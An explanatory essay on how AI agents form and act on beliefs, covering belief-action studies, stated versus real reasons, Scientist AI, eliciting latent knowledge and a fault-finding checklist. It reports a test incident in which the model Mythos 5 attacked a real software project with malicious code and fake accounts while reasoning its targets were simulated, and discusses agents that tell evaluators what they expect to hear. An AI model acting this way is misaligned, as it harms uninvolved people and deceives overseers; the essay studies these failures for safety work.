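The method tests whether a belief explains what a model does, which is the interpretive account's condition for having a belief. It does not show that the belief fits the evidence. The overconfident pump agent could pass easily, because its credence of 0.9 would predict its answers and bets.

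### Acting at the wrong threshold

A model can act predictably on a belief and still make the wrong decision. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the confidence level at which each model began to act with the threshold in its instructions. They illustrate the comparison with Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, acted closest to the instructed threshold. Weaker models had thresholds that were further off and varied with how the prompt presented the decision. These models often required more confidence to place a bet than to take an equivalent action that wasn't described as a bet.

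Suppose a model has a latent belief of 0.32 that the seal is cracked. If it acts on beliefs above 0.1 when given a threshold, but only on beliefs above 0.4 when offered a bet, it will usually shut the pump down in the first case and decline the bet in the second. Its belief is the same in both cases and only the level at which it acts differs, though an observer might think the model has changed its mind or never had a stable belief.

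Whether this is a failure of instrumental rationality depends on the model's goals. Declining the bet is a mistake for an agent that cares only about expected points, but could make sense for one that dislikes risk. Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on this. They cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues, that found inconsistencies between models' stated beliefs and their actions. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that such inconsistencies are much less common in the strongest models, at least for one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no question. Long tasks give a model many more opportunities to act against its stated beliefs.

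### Beliefs that change between runs

Smolin and Wilder also looked at how much a model's belief about the same case can vary. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each passage of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the passages.

Two runs of one model can start with the same evidence and reach different credences because they reasoned differently. If the evidence supports only one credence, at least one of them fails the epistemic standard. Each run might still act sensibly on the credence it reached.

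When an experiment asks about a belief in one run and observes an action in another, a mismatch may come from a difference between two runs that are each internally consistent. Smolin and Wilder found that other answers from the same run generally predicted a model's answer better than answers from a different run did, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers from a different run still had some predictive value, so a model's beliefs tended to be similar across runs.

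### The reasons a model gives for a choice

A model that reports its credence accurately may still be wrong about why it made a choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on every attribute. The model had to choose the option that best served a stated objective, such as patients' health over five years, and then name the attribute that had mattered most.

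Freedman and Toni used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. Suppose the estimated weights per level of difference between two drugs are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.9 for durability and 0.6 for adherence (how reliably patients take the drug). Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, drug B is two levels better on adherence, and they are equally safe. The total in favour of A is 1.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% chance that the model will choose A. Efficacy contributes most, so if the model chooses A but says that durability mattered most, its stated reason doesn't match the estimated weights.

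This method predicted 80.4% of new choices across four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The attribute a model named as most important had the largest estimated contribution only 61.0% of the time. The choices weren't arbitrary, since models named border thickness as the most important attribute in fewer than 1% of cases when Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label.

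Some mismatches mean little, such as naming safety when efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 1.4. The stated attribute differed from the one that contributed most in 42% of cases in the quarter where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

The estimates could also be wrong, since they assume that a model adds up weighted differences. To check them, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated and estimated attributes differed, and removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the estimated attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36%. The estimate was therefore usually a better guide to what the model's choice depended on, but the stated attribute often mattered too.

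In these experiments, a model's priorities work like beliefs about means. If it gives efficacy the most weight, it acts as if efficacy contributed most to patients' health. Freedman and Toni chose objectives with no single correct answer, so their results don't show whether the models chose well. They also tested smaller and older models than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same model, so the two studies together don't show that one model can report its credences well and its reasons badly.

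### An attack that the model called harmful

A case from a safety evaluation shows how hard it is to tell a bad belief from a failure to act on a good one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5, a model developed by Anthropic, attacked a software project unrelated to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

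Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it had believed the scenario was fictional.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing the attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said this would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly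 prominent in Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 may not have known the attack was harmful when it carried it out. Its answer to the question and the attack came from different continuations of the same summary, so they could reflect different beliefs. Unlike the instruction to continue, the question directs the model's attention to the people it might harm. When Mythos 5 continued the task, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. If it believed this, its mistake was the belief, and the attack may have been a sensible means to its goal.

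Another result counts against that explanation. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate didn't fall. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, it should have attacked less often, provided it believed the new information. So either it didn't update its belief during the task, or the belief made little difference to whether it attacked.

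If the belief made no difference, whether Mythos 5 was instrumentally irrational depends on whether avoiding harm was one of its goals. An agent that wanted to avoid harming people as well as complete the test would be acting against one of its own goals, but if it wanted only to complete the test, it would be choosing a means to that end, and the objection would be to its goal.

Even a sincere belief that the target was simulated might not have justified the attack for such an agent. Suppose completing the test is worth 1 unit and harming a real person loses 100. If the agent is 95% confident that the target is simulated, attacking has an expected value of 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4. Attacking is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99% confident.

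### Bad arguments in one direction

There is stronger evidence that Mythos 5 reasoned badly about whether its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for thinking the targets were simulated were often invalid. According to the Indian Express, AISI never saw it use a bad argument to conclude that they were real. Careless reasoning would probably produce some mistakes in both directions, so mistakes that always favour continuing the task suggest what AISI calls *motivated reasoning*, in which the desired outcome influences the conclusion.

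In the recreated test, the targets were simulated, so Mythos 5's conclusion was true. But its arguments were bad, much like Firth's case of someone who believes a true proposition because it is comforting. However, Mythos 5 might have noticed real signs of a simulation and left them out of its written reasoning, in which case its belief could have had a better basis than its arguments suggest.

Anthropic has described other incidents in which the evidence was different. In those tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A model that believed what it was told would have had a false but well-supported belief. An evaluator who looked only at the model's actions might not be able to tell that mistake from Mythos 5's.

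Anthropic also replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. So the situation didn't make an attack inevitable, but we can't tell from the comparison whether the other models differed from Mythos 5 in their beliefs or their goals.

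Evaluators could learn more by asking a model partway through a run how likely it is that its target is real, then letting the run continue. This would remove the difference between runs, but answering the question might change what the model does next. To check for this, evaluators could compare those runs with others in which they didn't ask.

For now, a model's statement in its reasoning that it thought a scenario was simulated isn't enough to explain what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat unwanted behaviour in such cases as important evidence of an alignment failure. They also warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor, because a person or program checking an agent's reasoning might accept a bad excuse.

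## Designing and assessing agents by three standards

When Mythos 5 reasoned badly about whether its targets were real, its mistakes always favoured continuing the task. If goals can distort reasoning in this way, one remedy is to build a system that reasons without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded LawZero, which is trying to build it.

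### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI has two parts. Its *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and gives each a probability based on the observations so far. Its *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories. Suppose the world model gives a probability of 0.6 to the theory that heat cracks pump seals and 0.4 to the theory that vibration does. A certain seal has a 50% chance of cracking this month if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is. The inference machine should answer 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. A system that adopted the more likely theory would answer 0.5. Exact averages are usually too hard to compute, so a neural network would approximate them.

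Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but one that gives double weight to one category does. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to output probabilities. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

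The epistemic standard applies fully to this predictor, but the instrumental standard does not, because the predictor has no goal. The doxastic standard matters because most training text records what people said, whether or not it was true. Scientist AI would treat "a technician wrote that the seal is sound" as an observation with more than one possible cause. The seal may be sound, or the technician may have wanted to go home early. The system would have to infer the state of the seal from the evidence instead of repeating what people tend to write.

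*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called *consequence-invariant training*. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not select or adjust the predictor based on the effects of its predictions. For instance, if it forecast that a bank would fail and the forecast caused the failure, training could not reward it for being right.

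They also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

We group all possible predictors by how far they are from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

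These numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor could cause the harms they have in mind only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because training doesn't directly reward such a pattern. Someone would still have to check both claims for an actual system. The 2026 paper gives requirements for separating facts from reported claims but no finished algorithm. Its guarantee also doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data.

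Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports two practical criticisms of the approach. It might be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and it might arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

### Choosing which questions to investigate

A predictor can answer questions without goals, but someone has to choose the questions. For scientific research, Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing the experiments with the highest expected information gain about competing theories. A separate program would propose experiments, people would carry them out or simulate them, and a safety check would reject dangerous ones.

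As with active inference, though, information gain doesn't determine which uncertainties are worth reducing. A program that valued every bit equally would check which side of a coin in a drawer is up instead of listening to the pump alarm. To make it listen to the alarm, someone must specify that theories about seals matter more, or that the answer should help with some decision. Either specification is a preference between outcomes, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by goal-directedness.

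Their best reply is that the preference can come from outside the predictor. The 2026 design puts any agency the system needs into ordinary program code, or *scaffolding*, that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of scaffolding that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and the scaffolding can then drop the proposal if harm is too likely.

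This keeps the predictor free of goals, but the whole system still has them. Bengio told Wiblin that one can ask an honest predictor how likely each action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, then use the answers to choose actions. The 2025 paper warns that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way, even by accident. If the scaffolding used the predictor only to find the action that would make the most money, accurate answers would make the system better at causing harm. Evaluators would therefore have to assess the scaffolding's goals as well as the predictor's accuracy.

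Even the predictor has to select which statements to consider, because it has limited computing power. The 2026 design includes an *Explainer*, which suggests intermediate statements to the predictor, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging whether a conjecture is true. The Explainer needs a standard for choosing these statements, but the standard can be how well they help to explain a fixed set of data that the system's actions won't change. Epistemic competence therefore requires some selection, but it requires preferences about the outside world only when someone has to decide which new evidence to collect.

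### Agents that seek accuracy as a means

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from the opposite expectation, that AI systems will increasingly pursue knowledge on their own. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and actively shapes the information around it. It might run experiments, report the news or decide which records in an archive are easy to find. They think people should trust such an agent only if it has three properties:

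- *Competence*: it can judge evidence, tell established facts from speculation, and keep its knowledge up to date. An agent that learns there is a new pope should also revise what it believes about the Church's views.
- *Falsifiability*: it can explain what its conclusion rests on, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would change its mind.
- *Epistemic virtue*: it avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge, and revises its beliefs when it should.

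Competence roughly matches the epistemic standard. Falsifiability is closer to the doxastic one, because Marchal and colleagues want the agent to reveal how it actually reached its conclusion rather than invent a plausible story afterwards. They don't require the agent to have beliefs in the human sense, since safety depends on how it affects people and other agents.

They describe current systems' pursuit of accuracy as "largely instrumental". For example, a model might check that a citation exists, but only because its training rewarded factual answers. The check is just as useful whatever the motive, but the motive matters when inaccurate answers are rewarded too. If a convincing fake citation would earn the same reward, the model has no other reason to find a real one.

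Marchal and colleagues suggest penalising agents that achieve their goals by misleading a person or another agent. This would give agents another reason to be accurate, but accuracy would still be a means to an end, and agents could also avoid the penalty by misleading people undetectably. Marchal and colleagues also want developers to instil a drive to seek information and check it. This is almost the reverse of Bengio's approach, and it has its own risk, because an agent that wants accurate predictions can get them by making the world more predictable. Such a drive is safer if the agent has little power over the events it investigates.

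### Why accurate beliefs do not guarantee accurate reports

An agent's motive for being accurate matters most when nobody can check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the task of getting an AI system to report what it believes in such cases. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee success.

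They represent training as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of arrows from causes to effects that includes the agent's answer and its reward. In one example, an agent reads a weather report and answers questions about the weather. The report gives measurements such as temperature and rainfall but doesn't mention sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the agent may be able to infer it. But the developers can't observe sunshine (it is *latent* for them), so no arrow runs directly from it to the reward.

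An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if the agent thinks it is the answer most likely to be true. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest call that isn't truthful. An agent is *robustly capable* if it makes the best possible choices for its goal no matter how the probabilities in its environment change.

Friedl and colleagues first prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's honest answers to a question are exactly the true ones if it has enough information to settle the question and is capable enough. The proof uses an earlier theorem related to the one that general agents contain world models. The result suggests that developers could produce honest agents by rewarding true answers.

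Developers can reward only what an evaluator *judges* to be true. Suppose an agent learns to assess computer code from an engineer's feedback. If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, the agent earns the most reward by repeating them. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent will then be an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answers the evaluator would give.

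Their main theorem shows that perfect feedback doesn't remove the risk. If the engineer judges all 1,000 training programs correctly, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator would both score 1,000 out of 1,000. But on a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest agent would report the flaw, while the simulator would call the program correct. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either one.

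The simulator's beliefs could be perfectly accurate. It may know about the flaw and also know that the engineer would miss it. It would then meet the epistemic standard, and its answer is an effective means to its learned goal of matching the engineer's judgement. Improving its knowledge would only make it better at matching that judgement.

The theorem doesn't show that training *will* produce a simulator, or how likely that is. It assumes that the training method is indifferent, which would not be true of a method that had some reliable tendency to favour honest agents, perhaps by examining their internal states. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Those assumptions make honesty easier to define than it would be for a real system with unfamiliar concepts.

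Their definition of honesty also allows an agent to leave out information that people may need. A pump agent with a credence of 0.32 that the seal is cracked would count as honest if it said the seal was sound, since that is more likely than not. But a credence of 0.32 is high enough to justify a shutdown, so the operators need to know it.

Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to Scientist AI too. Bengio and colleagues reply that their design partly avoids the problem, because users can ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it. The system must also reason through explicit statements, whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. They concede that the system might still have beliefs it can't put into words, but argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a complete solution to ELK.

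Much depends on whether the system learns to treat "the seal is sound" as a claim about the seal or about what a careful expert would conclude. Both interpretations would fit nearly all the same data. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the first because facts explain many different people's statements more simply. They acknowledge that this is an assumption for experiments to test.

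### Whether moral stakes bear on belief

Even a system that reports its beliefs honestly might hold beliefs that it shouldn't. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, ask whether moral and practical considerations should affect what an AI system believes. They count risk scores and medical predictions as beliefs, or at least belief-like states, because of how these outputs guide decisions.

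Their main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will commit further crimes. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one, got a 3. The first objection to these scores is purely epistemic. If Prater's record was the stronger evidence of future crime, and nothing else about the two people outweighed it, the scores didn't fit the evidence.

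Morality makes a separate difference only if a belief could be morally wrong even though the evidence supports it. The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that people can *doxastically wrong* someone, that is, wrong them just by believing something about them. Ma and Valton suggest that AI beliefs might do this too, but their intuitions differ on whether Borden's score wronged her even if nobody ever saw it or acted on it.

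They also defend *moral encroachment* and *pragmatic encroachment*, the views that moral or practical stakes can affect whether an agent ought to hold a belief. On the version they favour, higher stakes require more evidence. A program that is 75% confident that one patient has flu and 75% confident that another has cancer might need more tests before concluding that the second patient has cancer.

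Treating belief as a gamble on the truth gives a precise threshold for believing. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −2, the threshold is 2/3, so a credence of 0.75 is enough. If a false belief scores −9, the threshold is 0.9, and 0.75 is too low. The stakes change whether the program should believe the diagnosis outright, but its credence stays at 0.75.

*Purists* deny that stakes affect what is epistemically justified. Ma and Valton define this position but leave a full reply to it for elsewhere. A purist can explain the medical example by saying that the stakes affect only action. The evidence supports the same credence in both cases, but ordering another test is better when a wrong diagnosis could lead to needless surgery. The pump agent likewise changes only its threshold for acting when the cost of a shutdown changes.

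The purist approach has a practical advantage for systems that share their conclusions. Suppose a judge deciding whether to jail someone and a charity deciding whom to help use the same risk forecast. If the program lowered its credence because an unjust sentence would be terrible, the charity might overlook people who need support. Reporting only "high risk" or "low risk", with a threshold chosen for the judge, could also mislead the charity. If the program reports the credence the evidence supports, the judge and the charity can each apply a threshold that suits their own decision.

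Purism leaves open whether a belief can wrong someone, which philosophers call doxastic wronging. A purist could agree that a belief wrongs someone and still hold that the evidence supports it. Designers might then have a moral reason not to let a program form the belief. For example, COMPAS uses people's family history of imprisonment. Designers could leave this information out because it is unfair to judge people by their relatives, even if including it improves the forecasts. Purists can accept this because it is a decision about which evidence to use.

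Ma and Valton also suggest that a therapy program may owe it to a patient with low self-esteem to believe that the patient can improve, even without evidence. Here too it seems better to separate belief from action. The program can encourage the patient whatever outcome it expects, and it needs an accurate forecast to notice when the treatment isn't working.

### Finding the fault behind a harmful action

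Separating belief from action also helps designers decide what to fix after an agent has done harm. They can check its evidence, credence, basis, choice and goal, in that order, because each check relies on the ones before it. For example, they cannot tell whether a credence fits the evidence without knowing what evidence the agent had.

| Check | What to ask | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What information did the agent have? | Reconstruct everything it received before it acted, and compare this with the facts. | Fix the sensor, log or instructions. |
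| Credence | Did its credence fit that information? | Calculate the credence the evidence supports, and estimate the agent's from several kinds of question. | Correct its starting credences or how it updates them. |
| Basis | Did its credence depend on the information in the right way? | Replay the case with the evidence changed, then with irrelevant details changed. | Rebuild or retrain its updating on more varied cases. |
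| Choice | Was the action a good means to its goal? | Tell it the probabilities, vary them, and find the point at which it acts. | Fix its planning or decision rule. |
| Goal | Was this the goal people wanted it to have? | Compare the trade-offs it makes with the ones they would make. | Change what its design or training rewards. |

Assessment starts with the evidence the agent had, because it is easy to blame an agent for acting on false information. For example, Anthropic mistakenly told Claude that a test had no internet access.

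The credence check is the hardest to do reliably, since an agent that tells evaluators what they expect to hear may pass it. Designers should compare the agent's answers with its decisions, and with its internal states if they can read them. A conclusion that fails the agent's self-assessment also deserves a closer look.

Designers should complete all five checks even if an early one finds a fault, because there may be others. The checks may also find no fault, if the agent was just unlucky.

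In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent to watch a vaccine fridge overnight. One night the agent receives a warm temperature reading and does nothing. By morning the vaccines have spoiled, a loss of 400 units. Calling someone in to move them would have cost 20 units and saved them all.

The agent's evidence was accurate, so it needs no repair. The log shows that the warm reading reached the agent on time. Its records also showed that the cooling fails on 2% of nights, and that a warm reading occurs on 80% of those nights and on 5% of the others.

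*Credence.* The evidence supports a credence in a cooling failure of

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25

When the engineers replay the night and ask the agent the same question in several ways, its answers are all close to 0.25, so it passes this check too.

To test the basis of the agent's credence, the engineers replay the night with a normal reading, and the credence falls below 0.01, as it should. Then they restore the warm reading and change the records to show the cooling failing on only 0.2% of nights. The credence should now be about 0.03, but it stays at 0.25. The agent responds to the reading and ignores the failure rate, so its original credence was correct only because the hospital's fridge happened to fail on 2% of nights. The engineers need to retrain it on fridges with many different failure rates, although this fault didn't cause the loss.

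*Choice.* The agent did nothing, although at a credence of 0.25 this had an expected loss to the hospital of about 98 units, compared with 20 for calling someone. When the engineers tell the agent the probability of a failure directly and raise that probability step by step, it consistently starts calling for help at 0.8. A faulty planner would probably be less consistent. The engineers then find that the agent's training deducted 20 points for a call and only 25 for spoiled stock, which gives a threshold of 20/25 = 0.8, so the agent chose well for the goal its designers gave it.

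*Goal.* The designers set the penalty for spoiled stock when the fridge held only cheap supplies. The penalty should be 400 points to match the hospital's losses. That would lower the threshold to 0.05, and the agent would have called for help.

Fixing only the goal would lead to unnecessary calls if the hospital then bought a fridge that failed on 0.2% of nights. After a warm reading, the expected loss from doing nothing would be about 12 units, too little to justify waking the staff. But the agent would still have a credence of 0.25, well above its new threshold, so it would call someone in every time, at an average loss of nearly 8 units per call.
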